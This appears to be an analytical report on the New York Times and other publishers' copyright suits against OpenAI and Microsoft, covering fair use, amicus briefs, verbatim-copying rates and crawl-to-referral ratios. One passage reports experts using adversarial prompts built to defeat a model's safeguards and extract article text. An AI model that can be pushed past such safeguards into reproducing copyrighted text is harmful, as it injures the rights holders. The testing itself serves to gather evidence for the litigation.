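A site like this can cost a newspaper money by drawing away readers. It can also draw away advertising, since many advertisers buy space through automated systems that spread their budgets over thousands of websites. The publishers connect the evidence to market dilution and quote Judge Chhabria's suggestion in *Kadrey* that news may be especially vulnerable to this kind of competition.

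The $6,800 shows how cheaply someone could produce the articles, but not whether anybody reads them. The number of Prism's publications also doesn't show how many readers or advertisers they took from the Chicago Tribune or any other plaintiff. Even for books, evidence of actual displacement has been hard to get into the case. In October, Stein struck a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human-written ones (Albanese, 2026, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*). OpenAI's lawyers had argued that the study's author failed to disclose a conflict of interest over funding. The author denies any conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose striking the study.

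### The supporting briefs

Of the 56 amicus briefs, 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and eight neither, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026). Kang writes for Authors Alliance, which filed a brief against the dilution theory. Hendrix reports that the plaintiffs' supporters include the News/Media Alliance, Kint's Digital Content Next, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and Jim Albrecht, a former news executive at Google.

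Coverage of the briefs has concentrated on licensing and dilution and said little about referrals. Kang cites a tally from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that supports the defendants, in which at least 44 of the 56 briefs discuss market dilution and only licensing comes up more often. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, devotes a section of its brief to arguing that a strong market for AI training licences already exists. In another section, it argues that this case differs from the earlier image search engine cases on which the defendants rely. That distinction matters for the broken exchange, because the publishers need to explain why copying for search could be lawful when copying for a chatbot is not.

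Two other supporters make arguments closer to the publishers' complaint about companies that take without paying. The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, argues that OpenAI's unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem. The Association of American Publishers and three other organisations say that an overly broad reading of fair use transfers value from authors and publishers to industries that bore neither the costs nor the risks of producing the work. They want to protect "negotiated exchange", meaning licences. On that view, OpenAI could not make up for unlicensed copying just by sending publishers more visitors.

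## The case for OpenAI and Microsoft: no measured loss and no right in facts

OpenAI's defence does not depend on how many readers it sends to publishers. In its September brief in the news cases, *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI makes several arguments on market harm, each meant to be sufficient by itself. It argues that people get facts from ChatGPT, and that nobody owns facts. Even if losing readers who only wanted facts did count as harm, it argues, the publishers have not lost traffic or money. It adds that a publisher that objected to ChatGPT's visits could have blocked the bot.

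The blocking argument is narrower than the other two. It applies only to live retrieval, and mainly to copies OpenAI made before a publisher blocked access, so it could not excuse training.

### Facts and wording

US copyright protects the words of a report but not the facts in it. OpenAI's examples of facts include Gustavo Dudamel's appointment as music director of the New York Philharmonic and the battery life of a new iPhone, 24 hours and 31 minutes. OpenAI cites *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), in which the Supreme Court held that the work of gathering facts does not give anyone ownership of them.

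Suppose the Chicago Tribune publishes a 600-word article on the city budget. If ChatGPT copies out 550 of those words, the user has no reason to visit the Tribune. If it gives the size of the deficit and the result of the vote in two sentences of its own, the user may still skip the article. The crawl-to-referral ratio would be the same whichever way the Tribune lost the visit, but OpenAI argues that only the first kind of loss matters in copyright. The publishers' experts say ChatGPT substitutes for news because it satisfies people's demand for information. OpenAI says this is the kind of harm that an appeals court refused to count in the Google Books case.

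OpenAI also quotes a 2025 opinion in this litigation, in which Stein wrote that works are not substantially similar if they share only "general or underlying facts and ideas". That helps OpenAI defend ChatGPT's summaries, but it doesn't settle the publishers' main claim that the companies copied whole articles to build the product.

If Stein applies the same reasoning to the fourth factor, the publishers could prove that they lost millions of visits to ChatGPT and still fail to show substitution for most of those visits. That may be the law, though it seems hard on newspapers, since information is most of what people want from a news story and often the expensive part to produce. The argument is weaker for columns, criticism and long narrative articles, which people read partly for the writing.

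### How often ChatGPT repeats an article word for word

The argument about facts works only if ChatGPT rarely gives users the publishers' wording. OpenAI's expert searched a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim passages from the works in the case. The publishers' experts ran their own searches, and OpenAI reports these rates:

| Whose expert | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
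|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 830,000 |
| The Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 910,000 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 5 million |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 12.5 million |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 50 million |

OpenAI has said that more than a billion people use its models each week. If each had one conversation a week, there would be about 1,200 copied passages a week at the rate OpenAI's expert gave. The longest passages OpenAI mentions ran to 29 and 43 words, a sentence or two of a news story, and would hardly replace a subscription.

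OpenAI now filters out copied text, so recent conversations might contain less copying than older ones. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Wang ordered the company to hand over 88 million logs from before it introduced the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI's brief refers to 108 million conversations in all, the 88 million plus the 20 million. In their opening reports, the two sides' experts identified 68 alleged cases of copying in those 108 million, or about one in 1.6 million. If the experts searched both sets equally carefully, copying was not noticeably more common before the filter.

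Both sides also tried to make the models repeat articles. OpenAI's expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen works and found no copying in more than 68,000 answers. He then used adversarial prompts, which are designed to defeat a model's safeguards, on 19 works, one from each of the plaintiffs' outlets. More than 9,400 of these prompts extracted an average of 2.3 per cent of each work's text. Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used over 250 million prompts, some of them on models that OpenAI has not released. They got partial copies of fewer than 2.6 per cent of their clients' works, and these copies contained, on average, less than 4.4 per cent of a work's text.

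These tests are good evidence that people don't use ChatGPT to read old articles for free. They are less informative about close paraphrase, which can follow an article's structure and phrasing without repeating a long run of words. The publishers also dispute the sample, and if Stein grants the sanctions they asked for in July, OpenAI can no longer rely on the figure of 24.

Microsoft reports a much higher rate of overlap for Copilot. According to *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an expert for the publishers found that 59,545 of 8.2 million Copilot logs, or about one in 138, shared at least 16 words with news content that Copilot had used for its answers. An expert for the Center for Investigative Reporting identified 51 cases of what Microsoft calls "substantial overlap" with the center's work.

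Microsoft considers these numbers low because the 8.2 million conversations were chosen for mentioning the publishers' websites, which made them unusually likely to contain the publishers' text. A sixteen-word match can also be a quotation that every local outlet printed, such as a mayor's remark. But the Copilot figure suggests that a chatbot may repeat a publisher's wording more often when it has just retrieved the article than when it relies on training. Ian Crosby, the Times's lead counsel, told reporters that the evidence shows the companies used Times journalism to build products that can substitute for the newspaper's work.

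### Traffic, revenue and subscribers

OpenAI's second answer is that the publishers have not lost anything. It says one of the publishers' own experts made admissions about traffic to the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis since ChatGPT's release, but what the expert said about each is redacted in the public version of the brief. OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, found that people's adoption of ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the plaintiffs' sites. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised his study but presented no analysis of their own showing a loss.

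More of the financial record is public. OpenAI says the Times's revenue has increased substantially since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It also says the Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025 and is on course for 15 million by the end of 2027. Ziff Davis's revenue grew by 3.5 per cent in 2025. The brief also discusses the Daily News group's digital subscriptions, contributions from The Intercept's members and the finances of the Center for Investigative Reporting, but the important numbers are redacted.

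OpenAI also points to Ziff Davis's statements to investors. As of its 2024 financial year, Ziff Davis did not consider the threat from generative AI material to its businesses, and its annual report for 2025 did not list generative AI as a material risk. This is better evidence for OpenAI than the growth figure, because a listed company has legal reasons to warn its shareholders about serious threats. But a harm too small to matter to a large company's shareholders can still affect the market for a particular group of articles.

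The Times's advertising growth in 2026 supports OpenAI's account, but Ziff Davis's $54.8 million write-down of goodwill that August does not. Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the assets the buyer could identify. OpenAI filed its brief four weeks after the write-down, but the growth it cites for Ziff Davis is from 2025.

The Times has 12 million subscribers and probably depends less on visitors from search engines and chatbots than Ziff Davis, which publishes free health advice and product reviews. If chatbots are taking readers, the loss is more likely to show at Ziff Davis. But OpenAI argues on its public page about the case that the financial problems of others in the news industry began two decades ago, before ChatGPT existed.

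### Old articles and today's news

OpenAI says it is unsurprising that training on the works did no harm, because most are old. More than 95 per cent of the Times articles in the case predate OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds appeared before 1981. The works at issue include sports results from July 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and Colorado snow totals for a day in October 2023.

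Readers cannot learn what happened this morning from a 1976 television schedule or from a model trained on one. OpenAI says there is no evidence that people ask ChatGPT about facts in old articles, and even if they did, they would still need a newspaper for current events. On this view, training on the archive does not affect the main thing a newspaper sells, which is current news.

The argument is persuasive about most of the Times archive, but five per cent of six million articles is still about 300,000, and OpenAI gives no similar breakdown for the other plaintiffs. An archive can also have its own market among researchers, schools and subscribers. And even if nobody wanted the facts in old articles, a company could use those articles to teach a model how to write news, then sell a product that competes with the newspaper in reporting new events.

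The age of the works also does little to help OpenAI and Microsoft on live retrieval, where people often want recent news. The Times's latest work in the case is from 2024, when ChatGPT could already search the web.

### The chance to block the bots

The remaining argument is that publishers let OpenAI in. It depends on these dates, most of which PPC Land takes from OpenAI's brief:

| Date | Event |
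|---|---|
| 23 March 2023 | OpenAI announces the browsing feature and its bot, ChatGPT-User, and says the bot will obey robots.txt |
| 1 April 2023 | Times employees discuss the announcement |
| 27 December 2023 | The Times sues |
| January 2024 | The Intercept blocks the bot |
| Nearly a year after the announcement | The Times blocks the bot |
| April 2024 | The Times adds a hard block, which makes its servers refuse the bot's requests |

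The public brief redacts the dates for the other three plaintiffs. A publisher could turn ChatGPT-User away with two lines in robots.txt, and OpenAI also published its bots' IP addresses so that websites could refuse them. Reuters Institute research cited by OpenAI found that 48 per cent of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

OpenAI argues that the publishers' inaction gave it an implied licence, which is permission that a court infers from the owner's conduct rather than words. It relies on *Field v. Google* (2006), in which a federal court in Nevada held that a writer had impliedly licensed Google to store copies of his web pages because he knew how to tell Google not to and chose not to. OpenAI says search engines have copied nearly the whole web on this understanding for decades, and that the news plaintiffs run their own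 web scrapers.

The Times's discussion on 1 April 2023 suggests that people at the newspaper knew about the bot, which makes the case more like *Field*. But it is hard to believe that the Times gave any implied permission after it sued on 27 December 2023. If "nearly a year" means early 2024, the newspaper objected in court before it changed its robots.txt file.

*Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013) is a bigger obstacle. In that case, the same New York court rejected an implied licence defence from a service that scraped news stories for its customers. OpenAI says that because Meltwater had offered no expert evidence on robots.txt, the judge wrongly assumed the file could only allow or refuse all crawling. It says its own bots have separate names so that a publisher can allow one use and refuse another. The distinction is fair for ChatGPT-User but less convincing for the search and training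 bots, which can share a crawl.

The publishers reply that copyright is not an "opt out" system, according to PayAuthors. Ordinarily, someone who wants to copy an article needs the owner's permission first, and the owner's not objecting does not count as permission. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* says the publishers accuse the technology companies of imagining a world where they can freely copy entire articles. On this view, the 48 per cent figure helps the publishers as much as OpenAI, because it shows how many news sites had refused consent within nine months of the announcement.

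OpenAI also uses blocking in its argument on the fourth fair-use factor, which requires a court to ask what would happen if everyone copied in the same way. It says widespread browsing by chatbots would not harm publishers, since any publisher could opt out. OpenAI could answer the ratio the same way, because a publisher that dislikes giving 1,500 pages for one visitor can block the bots. But a block does not remove articles from a model OpenAI has already trained, and it does not by itself stop OpenAI from getting text through Bing or Common Crawl.

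The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI respected limits that publishers had set. According to PayAuthors, OpenAI said in October that it did not bypass paywalls and that it used a blocklist to exclude the publishers' domains. The publishers allege that an OpenAI researcher told OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall". That remark doesn't prove that anyone used the hack. But if the publishers' experts are right that 6.3 million of the works are in the training data, then either OpenAI started using the blocklist late or the blocklist missed many of the works.

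### Microsoft's position, and the missing answer to the 1,500 figure

Microsoft makes a similar case for Copilot. MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the publishers had "every ability to opt out of web grounding" and that there is "no evidence of market substitution". Microsoft adds that the publishers evidently prefer traditional search engines because they built their business around search results. This implies that a company that chose to depend on search traffic has no right to keep it when the technology changes.

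This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about the broken exchange, since copyright does not guarantee anyone a supply of visitors. Microsoft still has to explain why its own records show lower click-through rates from Copilot than from Bing. It could say that the missing clicks would have come from people who only wanted facts. Microsoft submitted declarations from two experts, Catherine Tucker and On Amir, on economic and consumer questions, but the public accounts of the motion don't describe their findings.

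No direct answer from either company to the 1,500 figure has turned up in coverage of the October oppositions or in OpenAI's public statements. PayAuthors' summary of OpenAI's opposition mentions neither crawls nor referrals, though the full brief is under seal and may discuss them. On its page about the case, OpenAI calls the Times's business "healthier than ever" and praises the controls it offers over its crawlers, but doesn't mention the ratio. On 30 October, OpenAI published extracts from 20 briefs that support fair use for AI training. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) says the selection leaves out every brief for the publishers.

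Microsoft has little reason to respond to the figure, because it is not about Microsoft's bots. OpenAI may not need to dispute it either. If nobody owns facts and the publishers have lost no readers, a ratio of 1,500 crawls per referral could be accurate without showing any harm that copyright law recognises. But if the figure is wrong for the plaintiffs, OpenAI is well placed to correct it. It runs both the bots and the service where people click the links, so it could probably calculate a ratio for each plaintiff's site from its own records.

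## The view that training and live retrieval must be judged separately

The publishers present the taking of pages and the loss of readers as parts of one broken bargain. Some outside parties have filed briefs asking Judge Stein to judge the two separately. The US government, the Wikimedia Foundation and Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, all think that training a model on articles is fair use, but each accepts that some other use, or some kind of harm, could lead to a different result. If Stein agrees, the crawl-to-referral ratio becomes much weaker evidence, because it divides pages taken mostly for training by visits that only live retrieval can produce.

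### The legal basis for separating the uses

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) cites the Supreme Court's ruling in *Warhol* for the principle that the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), for instance, the Court allowed people to record television programmes for private viewing, but said that reselling or publicly showing the recordings might be different. In the Google Books case, the appeals court whose rulings bind Stein separately examined and approved Google's search function, the snippets it displayed and the digital copies it gave to libraries.

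The publishers also divide the copying into five stages, so the disagreement is over whether harm from one stage can count against another. The government names three stages (acquisition, training and output) and concentrates on training. It does not list live retrieval as a separate stage, although OpenAI defends retrieval separately. *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, a client note from the law firm Lowenstein, says the government's approach would materially narrow claims about training.

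### Why training might be fair

The U.S. Department of Justice's main reason is that training gives an article a new purpose. A newspaper publishes the article to inform readers, while OpenAI copies it to teach a model the patterns of written language. Training also shows nothing to the public, so the department argues that it can't replace the article. If the model later reproduces the article for a user, a court can judge that output separately. As a matter of policy, the department also wants a strong American AI industry for national security and fears that only the largest technology companies could afford licences.

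Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, reaches the same conclusion from two decades of cases about technologies that copy works to analyse them. He argues that copying does not take the original's place if it does not communicate the author's expression to a new audience, and that such copying is fair unless it causes significant market harm. He notes that two federal courts in California have found training on books to be fair use, in *Kadrey* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the Houston Law Review, also finds that training has a transformative purpose, which is research into new AI, but says that courts must examine a released model's outputs use by use.

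Wikimedia's reasons are more practical. It has built machine-learning tools for years, and Wikipedia's editors use AI to find plagiarism and vandalism. According to The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit*, the foundation fears too narrow a reading of fair use would limit the tools available to projects like its own.

The government applies the separation unevenly. It argues that training is transformative and good for the public because people use the finished model to do things like edit emails, translate and write scripts. But when it discusses market harm, it says that anything the model might later produce is irrelevant to training. It is hard to see why the benefits of the outputs should count in judging training if the harms do not.

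Judge Chhabria considered training and outputs together in *Kadrey*, where he reasoned that a model trained on books could flood the market with competing ones. The U.S. Department of Justice calls this a mistake. It gives the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. It says Chhabria's logic would have made her liable to Hemingway every time she published something. This is a good example against treating all learning as infringement, but it leaves out scale, which is central to Chhabria's argument, since one novelist can't flood a market.

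Sag separates training from live retrieval less strictly. He says courts should judge how transformative training is by the model's outputs "under realistic conditions". That would presumably give more weight to ordinary ChatGPT conversations than to the publishers' 250 million test prompts.

### Where the briefs leave room for harm

Wikimedia distinguishes most sharply between training and live retrieval. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) reports the foundation's view that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers is probably not fair use. Wikimedia told the court that retrieval disturbs "the flow of information between human authors and audiences", and that neither side had explored this deeply. Rijo doubts the second claim, and OpenAI's brief does argue all four fair use factors for Browse.

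Wikimedia wants chatbots to follow the licence of any site they copy from. For Wikipedia, this means giving credit and keeping the material under the same open licence. The foundation says reproducing other works in answers should require the owner's permission, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (2026).

Wikimedia also has its own interests to protect, since chatbots draw visitors away from Wikipedia and its articles depend on newspapers as sources. It warns that ruling all of this fair use could lead to a more closed web with fewer such sources. This warning is close to the publishers' complaint about lost readers, and it concerns live retrieval, the use that referrals come from. OpenAI would dispute the word "reproducing", given the limits it says it places on quotation.

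Sag finds no harm from direct "expressive substitution" or to licensing markets, and he calls market dilution speculative. But he accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count as market harm in appropriate circumstances. This seems narrower than dilution, because the machine-written works would have to displace an original through the particular expression the model learned from it, not just through their number. In news, a chatbot might learn a columnist's style and arguments from her work and then supply similar columns to her readers. The ratio would not reflect this harm, because the chatbot could write the imitations without requesting a page.

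On 30 October, OpenAI published extracts from 20 briefs, including Sag's, although his supports neither party. It left out Wikimedia's brief, as Rijo notes, even though the foundation agrees with OpenAI about training.

Sag also says that "lawful access" to the works may matter under the fourth factor. He treats the use of unsavoury sources as part of the question of market harm, not as a separate use. In the news cases, it could therefore matter whether OpenAI got around a paywall or used the Times archive outside the terms of its research licence. Ignoring robots.txt would probably be a weaker example. The court dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had broken a digital lock by ignoring such files, and Kang quotes its finding that they are "merely requests". The ratio does not distinguish between kinds of access, because a free page and a paywalled page each add one crawl.

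Wikimedia goes further and contends, as Rijo reports, that scraping a web page is not by itself a "use" under copyright law. That conflicts with the publishers' attempt to hold OpenAI liable for acquisition. It would also undercut their statistic, because a crawl is an act of acquisition. If Wikimedia is right, 1,500 crawls would not by themselves be infringements, and a court would have to ask what OpenAI did with each page afterwards.

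### Splitting the ratio by bot

Cloudflare has not published a separate ratio for each of OpenAI's bots, but its other figures allow an estimate. Cloudflare gives each bot's share of all requests from AI bots in July 2025, when OpenAI's ratio was 1,091. GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User together made 32.7 per cent of those requests. GPTBot alone made 28.1 per cent, or about 86 per cent of OpenAI's total, and 86 per cent of 1,091 is roughly 938. The other two parts follow in the same way:

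| Bot | Main job | Share of AI bot requests, July 2024 | Share, July 2025 | Estimated part of the 1,091 crawls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Training | 11.9% | 28.1% | 938 |
| ChatGPT-User | Users' requests | 0.2% | 2.4% | 80 |
| OAI-SearchBot | Search | 0.0% | 2.2% | 73 |

The split is only approximate, because the shares cover all requests and the ratio covers only HTML pages. If GPTBot fetches more images or other files than the other two bots, its part of the ratio should be smaller than 938. A second Cloudflare table, which includes ordinary search crawlers such as Google's, gives nearly the same result (946 crawls for GPTBot and 73 for each of the others), but it has the same weakness. The bots' names also don't reliably show the purpose of a crawl, since the training and search bots can share one.

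Training accounts for most of the ratio, even with a generous margin for error. OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, is not designed to send visitors to publishers, and more prominent links or more clicks would not change that. So about six-sevenths of the July figure measures how often OpenAI requests pages to build its models, which is weak evidence that its answers replace articles.

The ratio creates a problem for the publishers if Stein judges training and live retrieval separately. Most of the crawls are for training and all of the referrals come from live retrieval, so the ratio doesn't describe either use. The number of readers who later click a link is irrelevant to training. The part of the July ratio that applies to live retrieval is at most about 153 crawls per referral, of which 80 came from users' requests. One question can lead ChatGPT to open several pages, so those 80 crawls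 may represent far fewer than 80 people.

The ratio may be lower still on news sites, where the same split would reduce Cloudflare's August 2025 figure from 152 to about 21 for search and users' requests combined. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because ChatGPT-User was unusually active on news sites, though counting the app clicks that Cloudflare missed would lower it.

However, even without training, OpenAI's ratio of 153 is about 28 times Google's July 2025 ratio of 5.4. With training included, it was about 200 times Google's. Cloudflare says that Google relies on unified crawlers, so Google's figure can't be split by purpose and may include pages gathered for AI as well as search. The publishers can therefore still make a weaker version of their comparison, which would be fairer to OpenAI than the one in their brief.

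### The copies that OpenAI's ratio misses

For live retrieval, the ratio can also understate the copying, because it leaves out the Bing snippets that OpenAI says make up more than 96 per cent of the alleged copies. Suppose the publishers identify 1,000 retrieval copies and one reader clicks a link. If OpenAI is right, at most 40 of those copies came from pages that its bots fetched, so the ratio would be no more than 40 to 1. With the snippets included, it would be 1,000 to 1, at least 25 times as high.

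Applying that factor to the whole web would be risky. The 96 per cent figure concerns the plaintiffs' works, and the Times and The Intercept were blocking ChatGPT-User for much of the period in dispute. When ChatGPT can't open a page, it may have only the snippet, so snippets could make up a smaller share on sites that allow the bot. But even on those sites, ChatGPT opens only some of the pages that Bing suggests, and the rest would also be missing from the count.

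Microsoft's bingbot made the requests that produced the snippets, so Cloudflare counts them towards Microsoft's crawl-to-referral ratio, which was 40.7 in July 2025. That ratio is not evidence about ChatGPT, because most of the visits that Microsoft sends presumably come from people using ordinary Bing search.

OpenAI's 96 per cent figure therefore weakens the ratio as evidence without disproving the publishers' complaint. A two-line snippet can contain the score of a match or the result of a vote, which is all some readers wanted. The size of the snippet still matters legally. The U.S. Department of Justice notes that the court in the Google Books case approved Google's snippets partly because they showed too little text to compete with the book. But Google showed them to people searching for books, while ChatGPT uses Bing's snippets to write an answer. Wikimedia's objection to retrieval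 seems to apply to both snippets and full pages.

### A 2025 ratio and earlier training

Before early 2023, ChatGPT had no web search to give readers links, so it would have sent publishers almost no referrals. A crawl-to-referral ratio for the pages used to train its first models would therefore have been enormous or impossible to calculate, whether or not the training was lawful.

Much of that text also came from Common Crawl, which OpenAI's crawl count leaves out. Common Crawl's bot, CCBot, made only 0.1 per cent of AI bot requests in both July 2024 and July 2025, according to Cloudflare. One organisation can fetch a page once and pass it to many AI companies, so the number of requests a publisher receives is a poor guide to how many models its articles helped to train.

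OpenAI's crawling had also changed by the time of Prince's interview in June 2025. According to Cloudflare, GPTBot's share of requests from OpenAI's three bots fell from about 98 per cent in July 2024 to 86 per cent in July 2025. Live retrieval was growing quickly from a very small base, so a figure from mid-2025 doesn't describe the mix of uses when the Times sued in 2023.

The Times's list of works in the case ends in 2024, so when ChatGPT-User requested same-day news in June 2025, it was not copying anything on that list, even if the request took a reader away from the newspaper.

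The publishers could still argue that the 2025 figure shows where the practice is heading. Later evidence can be relevant to earlier conduct because the fourth factor also covers the effect of widespread copying. The U.S. Department of Justice accepts that this effect can matter, but says any harm must come from the specific use in dispute. For training, the publishers would need to show that copying articles to build a model harmed the market for those articles. For live retrieval, they would need a figure that includes Bing's snippets, leaves out GPTBot and comes from their own sites.

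## Does the ratio show that publishers lost readers?

A publisher loses a visit because of ChatGPT when someone who would otherwise have come to its site gets an answer from ChatGPT instead. To count lost visits, a researcher has to compare the visits a site received with an estimate of how many it would have received if ChatGPT did not exist. The estimate might come from people who don't use ChatGPT, or from a group for whom the researcher has switched it off.

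The crawl-to-referral ratio contains no such comparison, because readers who stayed away are neither crawls nor referrals.

### The same ratio with and without a loss

Suppose people make 100,000 visits to a news site in a month, 100 of them by clicking links in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's bots request 150,000 pages. The ratio is 1,500, as in the publishers' brief. Here is how it responds to four possible changes:

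| Change | Visits by people | OpenAI crawls | Referrals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 150,000 | 100 | 1,500 |
| OpenAI doubles its crawling | 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 | 3,000 |
| ChatGPT takes 10,000 visits | 90,000 | 150,000 | 100 | 1,500 |
| ChatGPT takes 20,000 visits and sends 100 more | 80,100 | 150,000 | 200 | 750 |
| ChatGPT takes 10,000 visits and the site blocks the bots | 90,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

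The crawl-to-referral ratio doesn't measure how many readers a site has lost. If OpenAI doubles its crawling, the ratio doubles even if the site has as many readers as before. If the site loses 10,000 of its 100,000 monthly visits to ChatGPT while crawling and referrals stay the same, the ratio doesn't change. As ChatGPT becomes more popular, the site might lose 20,000 visits but get twice as many referrals. With crawling unchanged, the ratio would then halve in the site's worst month. A site that blocks the bots through robots.txt can bring its ratio down to zero, but ChatGPT can still answer from Bing's snippets and keep the same readers away.

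Even the 100 referrals are not all gains. Some of those people would have found the article through Google anyway.

The ratio can change greatly without a matching change in readership, as Google's did in 2025. Cloudflare found that its news customers received 15 per cent fewer visits from Google in April than in January. If visits to other kinds of site fell by the same proportion, that alone would have raised Google's ratio from 3.8 to about 4.5, but it rose to 22.5. The rest of the increase must have come from heavier crawling or from a change in what Cloudflare counted. A publisher that saw only the ratio might have thought that it had lost most of its Google traffic.

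Product design can also change the ratio. *Brands are the biggest winners of ChatGPT's traffic surge* (Pachal, 2026) reports that referrals rose 157 per cent overnight when OpenAI changed how ChatGPT displays links on 7 May 2026. If crawling stayed the same, that rise would cut a ratio of 1,500 to about 584. But brand homepages gained the most, so the average ratio across all websites could fall this much while newspapers gained very few referrals.

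### The claim that traffic is 750 times harder to get

Prince has drawn a stronger conclusion than these numbers support. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025) announced that the company would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid. In that post, he wrote that it was "750 times more difficult" to get traffic from OpenAI than from "the Google of old". He put Anthropic at 30,000 times and the Google of 2025 at almost 10 times.

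The post doesn't show how the multiples were calculated, but they match each company's crawls per visitor divided by the old Google's. Prince had put the old Google at 2 crawls per visitor and OpenAI at 1,500, which gives 750. The same division turns Anthropic's 60,000 into 30,000 and Google's 18 into 9.

"Difficult" is a poor word for the result because it wrongly suggests that a publisher has to work 750 times as hard for each reader, or that it gets one reader where it used to get 750. Suppose the old Google crawled 2,000 of a newspaper's pages and sent 1,000 readers, while OpenAI crawls 1.5 million pages and also sends 1,000. By Prince's measure, traffic from OpenAI is 750 times more difficult to get, even though both companies send the same number of readers. The extra crawling might raise the newspaper's server costs, but it doesn't reduce its readership.

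Leaving out OpenAI's training crawler also shrinks the multiple. The remaining ratio of about 153 to 1 for July 2025 would make traffic from OpenAI 77 times harder to get than traffic from the old Google. Cloudflare's ratio of 152 to 1 for news sites gives almost the same multiple, although Prince's 2 to 1 for Google wasn't a figure for news sites.

Prince's explanation is that people increasingly read derivatives of articles instead of the originals. He may well be right, but to test this he would need to know how often people visit a website after asking Google and ChatGPT similar questions. The number of pages a bot has requested doesn't show that.

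### Microsoft's low ratio and Copilot's missing clicks

Microsoft's ratio for June 2025 was 42, about one-fortieth of OpenAI's, yet the publishers' most specific evidence about clicks concerns Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot. If the ratio measured lost readers, publishers would have little to fear from Microsoft.

The court unsealed some of that evidence on 17 September 2026. *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that, in Microsoft's records, click-through rates to the domains of the Times and the Daily News group were 83 to 93 per cent lower in Copilot than in Bing search. If Bing users clicked 100 of every 1,000 links to those sites, Copilot users would click 7 to 17. PPC Land reports that the records also cover Ziff Davis's domains, but the unsealed range does not include them.

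Microsoft's ratio barely reflects how many visitors Copilot sends because it combines Copilot's referrals with Bing's. If Microsoft's crawler requests 42,000 pages, Bing sends 990 visitors and Copilot sends 10, the ratio is 42. If Copilot sent no visitors, the ratio would be about 42.4.

The click-through records are better evidence than the ratio. They describe the plaintiffs' own sites domain by domain, so they could reveal a problem that affects some publishers more than others. They also allow a comparison between Bing and Copilot, which the same company runs. But people use the two products differently. Someone who types "new york times" into Bing usually wants the newspaper's homepage and will click on it, and presumably few people open Copilot for that. These searches raise Bing's click-through rate, so part of the gap between the two products' rates would exist even if the Times had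 never lost a reader to Copilot.

A click-through rate doesn't show how many people moved from Bing to Copilot. If 2 per cent of Bing searches that lead to the Times moved to Copilot, and Copilot users clicked 90 per cent less often, the Times would lose 1.8 per cent of its visits from Bing. But if Copilot users were asking questions they would never have put to a search engine, their few clicks would be extra visits. The gap in click-through rates is large enough that Copilot has probably replaced some visits, but the records can't show how many.

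According to Davies and Guaglione, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that talking to chatbots "has substituted" for going to the underlying source, because the information is there on the AI platform. His testimony supports the publishers' claim that chatbots reduce visits to sources, but it doesn't show by how much. None of this Microsoft evidence measures ChatGPT's effect.

### An experiment on Google's AI Overviews

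The strongest evidence that AI answers reduce visits to websites comes from a randomised experiment on Google. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested the summaries that Google writes for many searches and usually puts above the links. They recruited 1,065 desktop Chrome users in the United States who agreed to install a browser extension, which recorded their browsing for two weeks in January and February 2026.

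The extension removed the AI Overview from every results page for 374 randomly chosen participants and moved the links up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The remaining 295 got AI Mode, Google's conversational search, every time they searched. In both main groups, over 95 per cent of people later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so knowing what the researchers were testing probably didn't affect their behaviour.

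Chance decided who saw the overviews, so the people without them show roughly what the others would have done. This is the comparison that the crawl-to-referral ratio lacks. These are the average numbers of clicks to outside websites per search, leaving out advertisements:

| Type of search | With AI Overviews | Overviews removed |
|---|---|---|
| Google would show an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google would not show one | 0.63 | 0.66 |
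| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

When an overview appeared, it cut clicks by 38 per cent. Agarwal and Sen reported in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that the reduction is 39.8 per cent in a revised version of the paper. For searches where Google wouldn't have shown an overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, as they should if the overviews caused the difference. Both groups also made about the same number of searches, so extra searches didn't make up for the missing clicks.

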